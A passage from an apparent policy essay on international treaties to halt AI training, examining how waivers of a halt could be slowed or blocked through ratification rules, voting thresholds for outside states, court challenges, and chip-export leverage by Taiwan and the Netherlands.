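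A ban on changing the rule after a warning can still make a waiver slower and more conspicuous. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, the two council members could agree on a waiver in an afternoon. After a warning, the treaty could instead require a formal amendment ratified by national legislatures. In the United States, that would normally mean a two-thirds vote in the Senate. During the months of ratification, training would remain halted, opponents could organize, and both governments would have to explain in public why a limit they had chosen was now wrong. The ban should apply only to changes that loosen the rule, because members may need to tighten it quickly if the warning reveals a danger they had missed.

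### A say for outsiders

People outside the leading states have the strongest reason to object to a joint waiver, so the most direct remedy is to let them block it. If their governments are full members and a waiver needs everyone's consent, the two leading states in the example would not pursue one, because they would have to compensate outsiders for a loss of 8 to save 2 between them.

Leading states can buy a waiver more easily if the voting rule requires less than unanimity. Suppose a waiver needs the consent of six out of ten outside members. If each expects to lose 0.8 from the waiver, six consents cost 4.8, which is still too expensive. If each expects to lose only 0.3, six cost 1.8, which the leading states can afford, although the ten together would lose 3. Small countries that know little about AI might sell their votes cheaply, and a leading state could threaten them as well as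 pay them. Unanimity protects the halt better, though any one member could then hold out for favours.

A halt treaty could give every country, including those that have not joined, the right to have the halt applied or to challenge a waiver in court. If the parties intended a non-member's right to be irrevocable without its consent, Article 37 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would bar them from taking it away on their own. The United States has never ratified the Convention, though it accepts much of it as customary law. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a court's judgment on its leading AI companies.

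The European case of 2004 suggests that, even if governments respected the court, a right to sue could slow a waiver and oblige them to defend it, but could not force them to halt. The Commission won, and the judges annulled the text that ministers had adopted, but the ministers did not have to act against France or Germany.

Some outsiders have stronger means of pressure. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. The Taiwanese and Dutch governments could promise to stop deliveries to any state that waived a halt. But Barrett's test applies to them too, because their companies would lose some of their best customers, and Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence. The promise would be more credible if they received something in return for carrying it out, for instance from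 the fund that holds the leading states' deposits.
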